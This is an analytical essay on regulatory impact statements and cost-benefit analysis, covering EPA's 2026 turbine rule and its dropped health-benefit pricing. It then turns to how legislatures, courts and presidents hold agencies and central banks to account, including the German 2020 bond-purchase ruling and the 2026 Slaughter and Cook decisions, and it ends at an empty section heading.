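A court reviewing a rule mainly asks whether the agency's reasons fit its evidence. An agency can pass that test without showing that the rule is worth what it costs, so many governments also require a regulatory impact statement (in the US, a "regulatory impact analysis"), which is a published analysis of a proposed rule's options, costs and benefits.

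### What the document contains

In the US, the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House budget office, tells agencies how to write these analyses. Its then acting head, Jeffrey Clark (2025), in *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215*, names accountability to the public as one of their purposes. The main parts are these:

| Part | What the agency has to show |
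|---|---|
| Problem | What has gone wrong in private markets or existing rules, and how badly |
| Baseline | What would probably happen without the rule |
| Options | What stricter, looser or different versions would do |
| Costs and benefits | The important effects, direct and indirect, in dollars where possible |
| Uncertainty | How far the estimates could be wrong |
| Distribution | Who gains and who pays |

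The choice of baseline can change the estimated costs and benefits a lot. EPA's *Economic Impact Analysis for the New Source Performance Standards Review* (2026) covers a rule on nitrogen oxides from new gas turbines, most of which generate electricity. For the largest, busiest turbines, the rule is based on equipment that cleans the exhaust with a catalyst. EPA counted no cost for installing this equipment because nearly everyone building such turbines already installed it. For the same reason, EPA could not count the cleaner air from that equipment as a benefit.

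Analysts combine the yearly costs and benefits into a net present value:

NPV = Σ (Bₜ − Cₜ) / (1 + r)ᵗ, summed over years t = 0, 1, 2, …, T

Bₜ and Cₜ are the benefits and costs in year t, T is the last year the analysis covers, and r is the discount rate, which makes a future dollar count for less than a dollar today. A positive result means the benefits exceed the costs.

To include deaths in the formula, analysts use the value of a statistical life, which they infer from what people will pay for small reductions in risk. If 100,000 people would each pay $130 to lower their risk of dying by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $13 million to prevent one expected death. US agencies use figures fairly close to that.

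Suppose a rule costs $100 million a year and prevents 20 deaths a year. If the analyst values each prevented death at $13 million, the benefits are $260 million and the rule shows a net gain of $160 million. If the analyst puts no dollar value on the deaths, the same rule shows a net loss of $100 million. Now suppose the rule limits a slow-acting carcinogen, so that each year's spending prevents 20 deaths two decades later.

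| How the analyst treats the 20 deaths | Net result of one year's spending |
|---|---|
| Prevented in the same year | +$160 million |
| Prevented 20 years later, discounted at 2 percent | +$75 million |
| Prevented 20 years later, discounted at 3 percent | +$44 million |
| Prevented 20 years later, discounted at 7 percent | −$33 million |
| Left unpriced | −$100 million |

An analyst who distrusts the $13 million figure can still help the reader by reporting how much preventing a death must be worth for the rule's benefits to equal its costs. In the same-year version, that value is $5 million, and legislators could argue about it without knowing any toxicology.

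### The White House as reader

In 1981, President Reagan's Executive Order 12291 made these analyses compulsory for each major rule, which usually meant one with an effect on the economy of at least $100 million a year. Agencies were not to regulate unless the benefits outweighed the costs, as far as the law allowed. President Clinton replaced the order in 1993 with Executive Order 12866, which is still in force. Under Clinton's order, benefits only have to "justify" costs, and agencies must also consider effects that are hard to measure.

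An agency sends OIRA its draft rule together with the analysis, and cannot publish either until the review ends, which can take 90 days. OIRA can send a draft back because the analysis is poor or because the rule does not fit the president's priorities, so the same office judges both the quality of the reasons and the rule's political fit.

Much of this review happens in private. OIRA generally publishes its letters returning a draft, but Clark calls them a last resort. He says the executive branch doesn't share the drafts or its discussion of them with anyone outside it, even Congress. After the review, a government website shows its dates and whether the rule changed. Clinton's order also requires the agency to identify the changes OIRA asked for, but not to explain why OIRA wanted them.

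Until 2025, independent agencies such as the SEC, the FCC and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission were exempt from this review. Presidents traditionally could not fire the heads of these agencies at will. President Trump ended the exemption in February 2025 with Executive Order 14215. He argued that the agencies had issued important rules without being accountable enough to the president and, through him, to voters (Federal Register, 2025).

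The order exempts the Federal Reserve's monetary policy but covers its regulation of banks. Tucker's argument about commitment would support roughly the same division. The division is less clear in practice, because a rule on how much capital banks must hold also affects how much they lend.

Before the extension, no outside reviewer of an SEC analysis could stop a rule unless somebody sued. The extension fills that gap, but the new reviewer works for the president and may be most lenient when the president wants the rule.

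### Scrutiny in other countries

Some governments have created bodies that are further from the politicians, and have given them less power.

| Body | Can a bad rating stop a proposal? |
|---|---|
| OIRA (US) | Yes, because the agency cannot publish until the review ends |
| Regulatory Policy Committee (UK) | No, it publishes an opinion and ministers may go ahead |
| Regulatory Scrutiny Board (EU) | It can delay one, but the European Commission can overrule it |
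| Office of Impact Analysis (Australia) | No, it publishes a rating and the government may go ahead |

In November 2024, the UK committee judged the government's analysis of its Employment Rights Bill not fit for purpose. It gave red ratings to 8 of the 23 assessments, including those for several of the costliest measures. The government expected the bill to cost employers up to about £5 billion a year. Opposition politicians repeatedly quoted the committee's judgment, but Parliament passed the bill in December 2025.

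The EU's board has more formal power. A proposal normally needs its approval before the commissioners consider it, and officials rewrite many analyses after a first rejection. But in 2021 the board twice rejected the analysis behind a directive on companies' responsibility for abuses in their supply chains, and the Commission still proposed the directive in February 2022.

A scrutiny board also has nothing to rate if officials skip the analysis. The Commission skipped it in 2025 when it proposed cutting back sustainability rules, including the supply-chain directive, saying the matter was urgent. The European Ombudsman found in November 2025 that the Commission's shortcuts amounted to maladministration, but the finding was not binding.

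So the body in the table with the strongest power to stop a rule is also the least independent. The others can embarrass a government, which matters mainly when it has a small majority or a minister who cares about looking competent.

### How good the analyses are

Researchers have mostly used scorecards to measure the quality of impact statements. Robert Hahn and Patrick Dudley (2007), in *How Well Does the U.S. Government Do Benefit-Cost Analysis?*, scored 74 EPA analyses from the Reagan, first Bush and Clinton administrations. More than 70 percent gave no figure for net benefits, and many included little about alternatives. Quality varied widely and showed no clear trend over time.

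In *Continuity, Change, and Priorities* (2013), Jerry Ellig, Patrick McLaughlin and John Morrall scored rules with large economic effects that executive agencies proposed between 2008 and 2010. They used 12 criteria, each worth up to five points. Some criteria assessed whether the agency seemed to have used its analysis. Scores were generally low, averaging less than half of the possible 60 points for 2008.

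Ellig and McLaughlin found that agencies wrote better analyses under a president of the opposite political leaning. Those with a conservative reputation did better under Obama, and those with a liberal one did better under Bush. They suggest that an agency close to the president's priorities can get its rules through with weaker work, as one would expect if the reviewer and the agency want the same thing. The two researchers worked at the Mercatus Center, which tends to favour less regulation, but this finding counts against both parties.

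The latest international figures measure procedure more than quality. In its *Regulatory Policy Outlook 2025*, the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, reported that 82 percent of its members required systematic consultation on new regulations, but only 33 percent gave direct feedback to the people who responded.

A scorecard shows whether an analysis includes a number, but not whether the number was right. Cost estimates are forecasts, like benefit estimates, even though they come from engineers and price lists. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, by Winston Harrington, Richard Morgenstern and Peter Nelson (2000), compared predicted with actual costs for 28 rules. The predictions were too high for 14 rules and too low for three. Some were too high because companies found cheaper ways to comply than regulators had foreseen.

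### Whether analyses change decisions

An analysis can shape a decision or be written afterwards to defend it. Outsiders usually see only the finished document, which looks much the same either way.

The best-known case of an analysis changing a decision concerns leaded petrol. The Reagan administration, which had made such analysis compulsory largely to restrain regulators, first considered loosening the limits on lead. EPA's economists then estimated that the benefits of removing most of the lead, mainly healthier children and less engine damage, would far exceed the costs. In 1985 EPA ordered refiners to cut the lead in leaded petrol by about 90 percent in less than a year.

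Such cases may be unusual. Hahn and Paul Tetlock reviewed the research in 2008 and found little evidence that economic analysis had much improved regulatory decisions overall. They still thought it worth doing, because an analysis costs very little compared with a major rule, so it only has to help occasionally.

Courts give agencies another reason to do economic analysis carefully. In *Business Roundtable v. SEC* (2011), a federal appeals court threw out an SEC rule because of flaws in its economic analysis. The rule would have let shareholders who had held at least 3 percent of a company's votes for three years put their own candidates for director on the company's ballot. Congress had expressly authorised the SEC to make such a rule, but the securities laws also required it to consider the effects on efficiency, competition and capital formation.

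The judges found that the SEC had framed costs and benefits "inconsistently and opportunistically". It assumed that shareholders would use the rule fairly often when it described the benefits, but less often when it estimated the costs. It had also failed to estimate what companies would spend to oppose shareholders' candidates, and had not properly answered the objection that union and state pension funds might use the threat of a contest to extract concessions.

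As in State Farm, the judges could find some of these faults by comparing one page with another. But they also called two studies that the SEC relied on "relatively unpersuasive", after the SEC had weighed them against studies with contrary findings. In State Farm, the Supreme Court had left that kind of judgement about evidence to the experts. The SEC did not appeal, and the following year it adopted internal guidance that brought its economists into rulemaking earlier.

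How far such a case can go depends on the statute. Judge Douglas Ginsburg, who wrote the 2011 opinion, also wrote the June 2026 opinion that upheld the soot limit, according to the Associated Press. EPA's argument that costs had been ignored failed in that case. The Supreme Court had held in 2001 that the Clean Air Act does not let EPA consider cost when it sets these limits.

EPA had nevertheless published an analysis of the soot limit, which estimated as much as $77 in health benefits for every dollar spent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *EPA says it will stop calculating healthcare savings from key air pollution* (2026). Clark's reason for publishing figures that the law forbids an agency to use is that they show the public what a rule is likely to do. Congress can also read them and change the law if it dislikes the result.

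### Value judgements inside the numbers

Critics such as Frank Ackerman and Lisa Heinzerling, in *Priceless* (2004), object that cost-benefit analysis presents moral choices as arithmetic. Someone has to decide what a life is worth in dollars, how much the future counts, and whether people in other countries count at all. A standard analysis also treats a dollar as equally valuable to everyone, so a rule that takes $10 from a cleaner and gives $11 to a banker counts as a net benefit.

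Defenders reply that officials make these choices anyway, and that writing them down lets others object. An official who rejects a rule as too expensive has put some limit on what preventing a death is worth, even if no one records it.

The White House's instructions for these analyses, known as Circular A-4, provide some evidence for the reply. In 2023 the Biden administration proposed lowering the discount rate to 1.7 percent, from the 3 and 7 percent in the 2003 version. After public comments it settled on 2.0 percent, as *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* records. The new version also recommended a global view of costs and benefits, and allowed agencies to weight dollars by the income of the people who receive them:

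weight = (median income / person's income)^1.4

Under this formula, a dollar to someone on half the median income counts as about $2.64, and a dollar to someone on twice the median counts as 38 cents. A critic who dislikes the exponent can replace it and recalculate. The Trump administration withdrew the new version in January 2025 and restored the old one, with its discount rates of 3 and 7 percent. For the hypothetical carcinogen rule above, using the same science but raising the discount rate from 2 to 7 percent would turn a gain of $75 million into a loss of $33 million.

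So the judgements are open to challenge, but mostly by people who know where to find them. Some are much less visible than a discount rate. Clark advises that if analysts cannot identify a market failure, an estimate that a rule's benefits exceed its costs may be a sign of missing costs or implausible assumptions. This may often be true, but it gives an agency grounds to distrust a favourable result before anyone has found a mistake in it.

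The most important choice is which effects to count. In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the Supreme Court held that EPA should have considered cost before deciding to regulate mercury and other toxic emissions from power plants. EPA had estimated the cost at $9.6 billion a year. The benefits of reducing the toxic pollutants themselves, where EPA could put a dollar value on them, came to only $4 million to $6 million a year. But the same equipment also removed fine particles, which raised the total benefits to between $37 billion and $90 billion a year. Whether the rule's measured benefits exceeded its costs depended almost entirely on counting these ancillary benefits, and the Court did not decide whether EPA could count them.

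### EPA stops pricing the health benefits

In January 2026, EPA stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles (PM2.5) and ozone. In its analysis of the turbine rule, the agency wrote that it "is no longer monetizing benefits from PM2.5 and ozone". It will estimate tons of emissions instead until it is confident enough in its models to price the effects. According to *E.P.A. to Stop Considering Lives Saved by Limiting Air Pollution* (The New York Times, 2026), an internal email applied the same language to all proposals from EPA's air office.

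That headline goes a little too far. Hirji reports in *EPA will no longer consider value of human health benefits* that EPA told Bloomberg that not pricing an effect does not mean ignoring it. The new document does describe how the pollutants contribute to asthma, heart disease and early death, but these effects no longer appear in the total.

EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis for the New Source Performance Standards Review* (2024) examined the Biden administration's proposed version of the same rule. Comparing it with the 2026 analysis shows what disappeared. The table gives the main figures from both for 2025 to 2032. The 2024 column uses a 2 percent discount rate and the 2026 column uses 3 percent.

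| | Proposed rule, November 2024 | Final rule, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of stricter standards | $166 million | $19.4 million |
| Savings from looser standards | None counted | $53 million to $106 million |
| Health benefits of lower emissions | $195 million or $674 million | Not priced |
| Harm from other emissions the rule would increase | $88 million or $169 million | Not priced |
| Net result | −$59 million or +$340 million | +$34 million to +$87 million |

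The totals do not show which rule was better, because the two columns describe different rules and the final version is much less demanding. In 2024, an opponent could use the totals to point out that, on one of EPA's two estimates, the proposal would do more harm than good. In 2026, the looser standards appear only as savings and the stricter ones only as costs, so on these numbers alone, EPA should have dropped the stricter standards altogether.

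EPA defends the change by arguing that precise dollar figures gave the public too much confidence in uncertain science, and this argument deserves some weight. For the turbine proposal, EPA had multiplied the tons of pollution by an average benefit per ton, although the harm from a ton depends on the weather and on how many people live downwind. It had no such average for turbines, so it borrowed figures from industrial boilers, power plants and gas pipelines. EPA also says that effects are harder to estimate where the air is already fairly clean. Under one of the two estimates for the 2024 proposal, the rule was worth having, and under the other it was not.

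Uncertainty about benefits is a reason to report wider ranges, not to omit the estimate. Joseph Goffman, who ran EPA's air office under Biden, told Bloomberg that EPA could express its uncertainty with a range, as it had done before. In *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, economists at Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington, answered EPA's arguments one at a time and pointed out that the agency had used these peer-reviewed methods for decades.

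EPA did use ranges for the savings. It did not know how many operators would build the large, efficient turbines that the final rule favours, so it assumed two to four every five years. It also assumed a gas price, a construction cost and a level of use for each turbine over 30 years. It is hard to see why this uncertainty is acceptable for fuel but not for health.

The savings estimate has another weakness, which is that EPA counted the fuel saved over the full 30-year life of each efficient turbine built by 2032 but counted the running costs of the stricter standards only until 2032. It disclosed both choices, four pages apart. It also said it had probably overestimated those costs for a different reason, so the total could be off in either direction. Very few citizens will notice the mismatch, but an economist working for an environmental group can find it in an afternoon.

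The tonnage estimates also don't show whether the air will get cleaner. EPA's yearly figures, added up through 2032, show that the final rule could cut nitrogen oxide emissions by 765 tons or raise them by 220 tons, compared with keeping the old standards. Without a dollar value for those emissions, a reader cannot weigh either outcome against $34 million. Richard Revesz, a law professor at New York University, made the general point in KIOS's *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits* (2026) that benefits are easier to ignore when the costs have a dollar figure and the benefits do not.

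### Whether anyone can make EPA put the figures back

OIRA could in principle object, because under Clark's guidance agencies should count important indirect effects and estimate benefits in dollars where feasible. But OIRA works for the same president whose appointees made the change. Outsiders cannot enforce the presidential orders either, since the 2025 order, like others of its kind, states that it creates no rights anyone can use against the government in court.

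That leaves the statutes and the arbitrary-and-capricious test. Jeff Holmstead, who led EPA's air office under George W. Bush, told NPR that agencies must consider both costs and benefits but that no enforceable rule specifies how, according to his law firm, Bracewell (2026). A challenger could reply that clean-air rules exist to protect health, so an agency that leaves health out of its comparison has ignored an important aspect of the problem. *Michigan* is a helpful precedent, since it would be odd to require an agency to consider a rule's costs but not the effects of a repeal on people's health.

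A court may soon have to choose between these views. When EPA repealed its 2024 limits on mercury and other toxic emissions from power plants, it again put a dollar value on the savings to industry but not on the effects on health. Environmental groups and a coalition of states challenged the repeal in March 2026, and National Law Review's *The EPA’s MATS Repeal May Signal a Broader Shift on Ancillary Benefits* (2026) identifies the missing benefits as the central legal issue. EPA argues that benefits from reducing pollutants the statute does not target should not be the basis for the decision. This defence differs from the one it gave for the turbine rule and may be stronger.

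EPA may find the way it made the change harder to defend than the change itself. Seth Johnson, a lawyer at Earthjustice, which often sues the agency, told Random Lengths News (*When Lives Don't Count*, 2026) that the turbine proposal did not indicate that EPA might stop putting a dollar value on health benefits. If so, the economists who later criticized EPA's reasoning in detail could not do so while the agency was still required to respond.

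Outsiders can still estimate the costs and benefits themselves. In February 2026, EPA revoked its finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, on which it had based its climate standards for cars. In November, Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* estimated that repealing the standards for cars and power plants would cause about $780 billion of harm through dirtier air, on top of the damage to the climate. Neal Fann, who co-wrote the paper, had helped develop the benefit-per-ton method that EPA was no longer using. But the comment period on the car standards had closed long before, and EPA had no duty to reply.

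## Legislatures, courts and presidents that can demand an answer

Unlike outside economists, legislatures, courts and presidents can make an agency reply. A committee can summon an official, a court can block a decision until the agency explains it, and a president can fire the people responsible. But some of these institutions can do very little about an answer they dislike, as central banks show.

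| | Federal Reserve | ECB | Bank of England |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular questioning | Chair testifies to each chamber of Congress twice a year | President appears before a committee of the European Parliament four times a year | MPC members appear before the Commons Treasury Committee, usually four times a year |
| Who can change the goal | Congress, by ordinary law | All EU member states, by amending the treaties | The chancellor, who restates the inflation target every year |
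| Who can remove a top official | The president, for cause | The EU's Court of Justice, at the ECB's own request | The Bank, with the chancellor's consent |

### Hearings and open letters

Congress has required regular reports on monetary policy since the 1970s. The Federal Reserve's chair now brings a written report to each chamber's banking committee and takes questions. These hearings matter more since Warsh cut back other communication. Each member of the House committee gets five minutes, so a chair who answers at length will face few follow-up questions.

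A hearing that goes badly has no immediate consequence for the Federal Reserve. Congress can amend the Federal Reserve Act, and the Senate can refuse to confirm the next nominee, but both take time. Congress can't threaten to cut the Federal Reserve's annual budget, because the Federal Reserve sets its own. A 1978 law also bars GAO from auditing decisions on monetary policy.

The European Parliament has even less power over the ECB. The EU treaties forbid the ECB to take instructions from anyone. Parliament gives an opinion on nominees to the ECB's Executive Board, but national leaders appoint them. A member who is dissatisfied with the ECB president's answer can ask again at the next quarterly hearing, known as the Monetary Dialogue, or send a written question, which the ECB answers publicly. In 2023 the two institutions set out these practices in an exchange of letters but added no sanction.

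In Britain, the governor of the Bank of England must write an open letter to the chancellor, the UK's finance minister, if inflation is more than one percentage point above or below the 2 percent target. The letter must explain why inflation missed the target, what the MPC is doing about it and how long inflation will take to return to the target. If inflation is still that far off three months later, the governor must write again.

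The first letter came in April 2007, almost ten years after the MPC began work, when inflation reached 3.1 percent. In 2010 and 2011, Mervyn King, then governor, wrote one every three months. In February 2011 he blamed a higher sales tax, the earlier fall in the pound and rising commodity prices. He also argued that forcing inflation down quickly would have made output less stable. This was a useful public admission that the MPC was accepting some inflation to keep the economy steadier. The chancellor, George Osborne, accepted the explanation.

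Anyone can tell from the published inflation figures when the governor owes the chancellor a letter, and the governor cannot decide that an explanation is unnecessary. But missing the target carries no automatic penalty. The chancellor is also a somewhat compromised judge, because a government facing an election often wants low interest rates.

Legislators have more effect when the fault is easy to understand without expertise in economics. In March 2017 the Treasury Committee found that Charlotte Hogg, a new deputy governor of the Bank of England, had fallen short of the standards her job required. She had not declared that her brother held a senior post at Barclays, which the Bank helps to regulate. The committee had no power to remove her, but she resigned the same day.

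### What legislators ask

In *Central Banks in Parliaments* (2020), Fraccaroli, Giovannini and Jamet used text analysis to study hearings of the Federal Reserve, the ECB and the Bank of England from 1999 to 2019. The topics depended mainly on the central bank's legal objectives. When unemployment was higher, the hearings dealt less with price stability. The tone was more negative when inflation was further from the central bank's aim and when economic uncertainty was greater.

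Legislators do seem to respond to how well central banks are doing. But topics and tone don't show whether a question exposed a weak argument or whether the official later reconsidered.

For a 2017 article, *Nonverbal Contention and Contempt in U.K. Parliamentary Oversight Hearings*, Schonhardt-Bailey coded faces and gestures in British hearings from 2010 to 2015. Anger and contempt were more common when members of Parliament questioned ministers about taxes and spending than when they questioned central bankers. The central bankers tended to look conciliatory, as if they accepted that they owed Parliament an answer. Calmer hearings might mean that the discussion was better or that members felt less able to attack.

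There is little evidence that demanding answers from officials changes policy. Sarah Binder and Mark Spindel's *The Myth of Independence* (2017) traces how Congress has treated the Federal Reserve since 1913. Congress pays attention mainly when the economy is doing badly, and in a crisis it tends to blame the Federal Reserve and then rewrite its powers. The threat of new legislation may therefore influence officials more than any particular question does. That influence is hard to measure because officials may change course before anyone drafts a law.

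Researchers have better evidence on private pressure from presidents. In *Estimating the Effects of Political Pressure on the Fed* (2024), Thomas Drechsel used archival records to count meetings and calls between presidents and Federal Reserve officials from 1933 to 2016. To separate pressure from ordinary contact, he used the well-documented case of Richard Nixon, who pressed Fed chair Arthur Burns for looser monetary policy before the 1972 election. Drechsel estimates that such pressure raised prices strongly and persistently without raising output. An official who answers hostile questions in public leaves a record that others can judge, which is one reason the calls missing from Warsh's calendar matter.

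### The German judgment of May 2020

National parliaments have almost no hold over the ECB. In May 2020 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court tried to give the German one some leverage.

The case concerned the Public Sector Purchase Programme, under which the ECB and the national central banks had been buying government bonds since March 2015 to raise inflation from very low levels. By late 2019 they had bought about €2.1 trillion. Several Germans, including the politicians Peter Gauweiler and Bernd Lucke, complained that the ECB was making economic policy, which the EU treaties leave mainly to the member states. They argued that this violated their right to vote, because the ECB was using power that German voters had not authorised it to use.

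The German judges could not annul an ECB decision themselves, so in 2017 they referred the case to the EU's Court of Justice. In *Weiss* (2018), that court upheld the programme. It found that the ECB had explained its decision adequately and saw no obvious error in its economic reasoning. The court counted press releases, press conferences and published accounts of meetings as part of the explanation.

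On May 5, 2020, the German court voted seven to one not to follow that ruling. Under German law, a measure is proportionate if it is suitable for its purpose, necessary to achieve it, and does harm that is reasonable in relation to its benefits. The German judges thought the EU court had given the last requirement almost no effect. Nobody had made the ECB weigh higher inflation against the side effects of its purchases, such as poor returns for savers, higher house prices and the survival of companies that would otherwise have failed.

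The judges found that the ECB had not shown that it had weighed these side effects against the benefits. They did not find that the side effects outweighed the benefits, and they rejected the more serious charge that the ECB was illegally financing governments.

Because the court had no authority over the ECB, it addressed its order to the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank. The Bundesbank had to stop taking part after three months unless the ECB's Governing Council demonstrated proportionality in a "comprehensible and substantiated manner". The court also held that the German government and the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, had violated the complainants' rights by failing to challenge the ECB.

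The ECB insisted that it answered only to the EU court, so it could not be seen to obey a national one, but it could hardly let its largest member drop out. At its meeting in early June, the Governing Council discussed the benefits and side effects of its bond purchases, and the account published later that month described the discussion. The ECB also let the Bundesbank pass documents, some of them unpublished, to the German government and the Bundestag.

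The finance minister considered the documents sufficient. On July 2 the Bundestag agreed, adopting a motion from four parties, two of them in opposition. The Bundesbank kept buying bonds. In April 2021 the court rejected a request from some of the complainants to enforce its judgment. The European Commission began proceedings against Germany for defying the EU court, but dropped them that December after Germany formally affirmed that EU law takes precedence.

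### Whether the court gained any control

The ruling did not change the bond purchases, and the ECB merely explained a policy it had already chosen. Members of the Bundestag had about a week to consider some difficult economics. Rival economists could not check all of the material for them because part of it was confidential.

The court had also asked the central bank to weigh the effects of its policy without saying how much each should count. An economist can estimate the effects on inflation and house prices, but how much extra inflation justifies a given rise in house prices is a political choice. Neither the judges nor the legislators had made that choice, so it's hard to imagine a competent central bank failing the test.

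The ruling changed what the ECB routinely considers. In its strategy statement of July 2021, the Governing Council committed to evaluating the proportionality and possible side effects of its monetary policy decisions. Outsiders can now quote this commitment when they ask about side effects at every hearing. German legislators also read material they had not previously sought.

All this seems closer to paperwork than control, though the paperwork was better than before. It also did some harm, because the Polish government, which was fighting the EU court over the independence of Polish judges, welcomed the German example.

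### Accountability through dismissal

In the German case, a court demanded reasons and left the officials in place. The US Supreme Court took nearly the opposite approach to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces laws against unfair competition and consumer deception.

Five commissioners run the FTC, each for a seven-year term. By law, the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 President Trump fired its two Democratic members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without alleging any of these. He told them that keeping them was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued, relying on *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), where the Supreme Court upheld the same protection for the same agency. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*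 (2026), courts at first applied that decision broadly to agencies run by a board.

The Supreme Court overruled the 1935 case in *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided six to three on June 29, 2026. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to one president, and that the FTC uses that power because it writes binding rules, judges cases in-house and sues companies for penalties under about 80 statutes. He concluded that FTC commissioners are the president's subordinates and that the president may dismiss them at will.

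Roberts also presented this as a theory of accountability. He argued that voters cannot tell whom to blame when several people share power, but know whom to thank or fire when officials answer to the president and the president answers to voters. He added that protecting officials from the president doesn't free them from politics and often makes them more obedient to Congress.

This theory would strengthen the connection between agencies and voters, which Mashaw called notoriously thin. Its weak point is voters' control over the president. Voters judge a president on everything at once, and few will choose a candidate because of a rule on mergers. President Trump is in his second term and cannot run again, so voters can punish his party but cannot vote him out.

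Reasons also play almost no part in the theory. The president can dismiss a commissioner for a well-argued decision as easily as for a careless one, and owes the commissioner no explanation. Courts can still strike down a badly reasoned FTC rule, but the commissioners now also write for a president who can dismiss them and who may care more about the result than the argument.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote the dissent, joined by Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson. She argued that the Constitution leaves this question to Congress and the president, who had agreed for well over a century that some decisions should depend on expertise and not only on who holds office. She quoted the 1935 Court's warning that an official who serves at another's pleasure "cannot be depended upon to maintain an attitude of independence".

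Justice Neil Gorsuch voted with the majority, but his concurrence is in some ways the more worrying opinion. Congress gave these agencies power to make rules and settle disputes, perhaps only because it thought the president would not control them, and now he does. Gorsuch wrote that electoral accountability "cannot be the only thing". He imagines a company that has displeased the White House. It might survive an investigation by one agency, but then face a hostile rule from a second and a prosecution for an offence invented by a third.

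### A governor's right to reply

On the same day, however, the Court ruled five to four in *Trump v. Cook* (2026) that Lisa Cook, a member of the Federal Reserve's Board of Governors, could stay in office while she challenged her dismissal. Only Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh were in the majority in both cases.

Federal Reserve governors serve 14-year terms unless the president removes them "for cause". On August 20, 2025, the head of a federal housing agency posted a letter accusing Governor Lisa Cook of mortgage fraud. He alleged that in 2021, before she joined the Federal Reserve, she had claimed two homes as her main residence to get better loan terms. Less than half an hour later, President Trump posted that she must resign, and five days after that he sent her a dismissal letter. No president had tried to fire a governor before.

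The Court rejected three arguments from the government, each of which would have left the protection with little force. The government argued that courts could not review the president's judgement that he had cause. It also argued that, if they could, almost any concern about a governor's conduct or competence would be enough. Finally, it argued that even if the dismissal was illegal, no court could keep Cook in her job while the case continued.

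The court decided the case on procedure. When Congress passed the Federal Reserve Act in 1913, the settled rule was that an official with a fixed term and protection against dismissal must receive notice of the charges and a chance to answer them. President Trump had not given Cook that chance, because a social media post telling her to resign did not qualify. He owed her some explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline. An exchange of letters would have been enough, without a trial or a meeting.

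President Trump had given reasons for removing Cook. His letter described two mortgage agreements, signed two weeks apart, each naming a different home as her main residence for the following year. But he had left out the exchange that, for Bovens, turns an explanation into accountability. After *Cook*, a president who wants to remove a governor has to put the case to the governor before deciding, and then defend it to a judge.

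The Court also indicated that judges in such a case should ask whether the charge shows that the governor is unfit for the job or is an excuse to install someone "more congenial". Quoting his own census opinion, Roberts wrote that judges need not be more naive than ordinary citizens. He added that if any old mistake could serve as a pretext, governors would have that in mind when deciding how to vote.

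Notice and a chance to reply may only delay a determined president, who can read the reply and still fire the governor. The "substantial threshold" that the Court set for cause is the stronger protection. It depends on how serious the misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's duties, but the Court declined to define it further.

### Dissents and unanswered questions

Justice Clarence Thomas thought the Court had contradicted itself. The majority had defended the Federal Reserve's independence by comparing it with the First and Second Banks of the United States, founded in 1791 and 1816, which presidents did not control. Thomas replied that those banks had no government power over anyone else. The Federal Reserve Board writes binding rules, imposes fines and bans people from banking, much as the FTC regulates other businesses. In his view, the president may therefore dismiss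 a governor for any reason and by any procedure.

Justice Amy Coney Barrett made a narrower version of the same complaint. She asked how history could support both a rule without exceptions and an exception to it. The government had not challenged the constitutionality of the governors' protection, so she would not have decided that question. Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Gorsuch, also thought the Court had decided far too much at an early stage of the case.

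The dissenters make the stronger historical argument, but the problem of commitment is a sounder reason to distinguish the Federal Reserve from the FTC. It explains why the Federal Reserve should set interest rates independently, and nothing comparable explains why the FTC should be independent. But it does not justify the Board's independence in setting debit-card payment fees, one of Thomas's examples.

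The two decisions left a good deal open:

- Nobody has established what Cook did. The record did not even contain the mortgage documents, and the president may try again with proper notice.
- The Court did not decide whether mortgage fraud before taking office would be sufficient cause.
- It upheld the Federal Reserve's existing powers, but suggested that Congress might not be able to add regulatory powers only loosely connected to monetary policy.
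- *Slaughter* did not settle whether judges of specialised bodies such as the Tax Court can keep their protection.

Ordinary civil servants, who write most of an agency's reasons, may be affected too. One expert told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the Court had notably made no exception for the laws that protect them from arbitrary dismissal, although other precedents still protect them. Gorsuch noted that the administration had already moved tens of thousands more positions into a category without the usual protection.

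For now, the Federal Reserve is the only exception to the rule in *Slaughter*. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) suggests that other agencies may have to find a founding-era counterpart to justify their independence. That would be an odd test, since an agency can have a serious commitment problem even if nothing like it existed in 1791.

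### Who can change the mandate

A court can demand reasons and a president can dismiss officials, but neither can supply instructions that the legislature never gave. Van 't Klooster's criticism of central banks centres on this point. He and the legal scholar Nik de Boer examined the German case in *The ECB, the Courts and the Issue of Democratic Legitimacy after Weiss* (2020).

They argue that the ECB has an authorisation gap. The governments that wrote its mandate in the early 1990s did not foresee that it would buy trillions of euros of bonds, so they never decided how it should weigh the effects of those purchases. Judges cannot close that gap by asking for a better explanation. If anything, a proportionality test encourages the ECB to decide for itself how much the interests of savers, tenants and governments should count.

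The treaties already require the ECB to support the EU's general economic policies when this does not endanger price stability. But the list of possible aims is so long that the ECB can pick among them. Van 't Klooster and de Boer want the EU's elected political institutions to decide which aims matter most, while the ECB stays independent in how it pursues them.

The political theorist Leah Downey goes further in *Delegation in Democracy* (2021) and her book *Our Money* (2025). She argues that delegation's legitimacy depends more on whether legislators can revisit and change the mandate, and do so from time to time. Many defenders of delegation consider it enough that the legislature deliberated carefully beforehand and holds good hearings afterwards, but a good debate in 1977 does not give today's voters any control. Legislators who never use a power also forget how to use it, and their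 lack of knowledge then becomes an argument for leaving the experts alone.

American history gives her some support. Congress last rewrote the Federal Reserve's main goals in 1977, and the Federal Reserve chose its 2 percent target in 2012 without a vote in Congress. The First and Second Banks, on which the Supreme Court relied in *Cook*, had 20-year charters. Congress let the first expire in 1811, and President Jackson vetoed the renewal of the second. The regional reserve banks also began with 20-year charters, which Congress made permanent in 1927.

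### The reply from credible commitment

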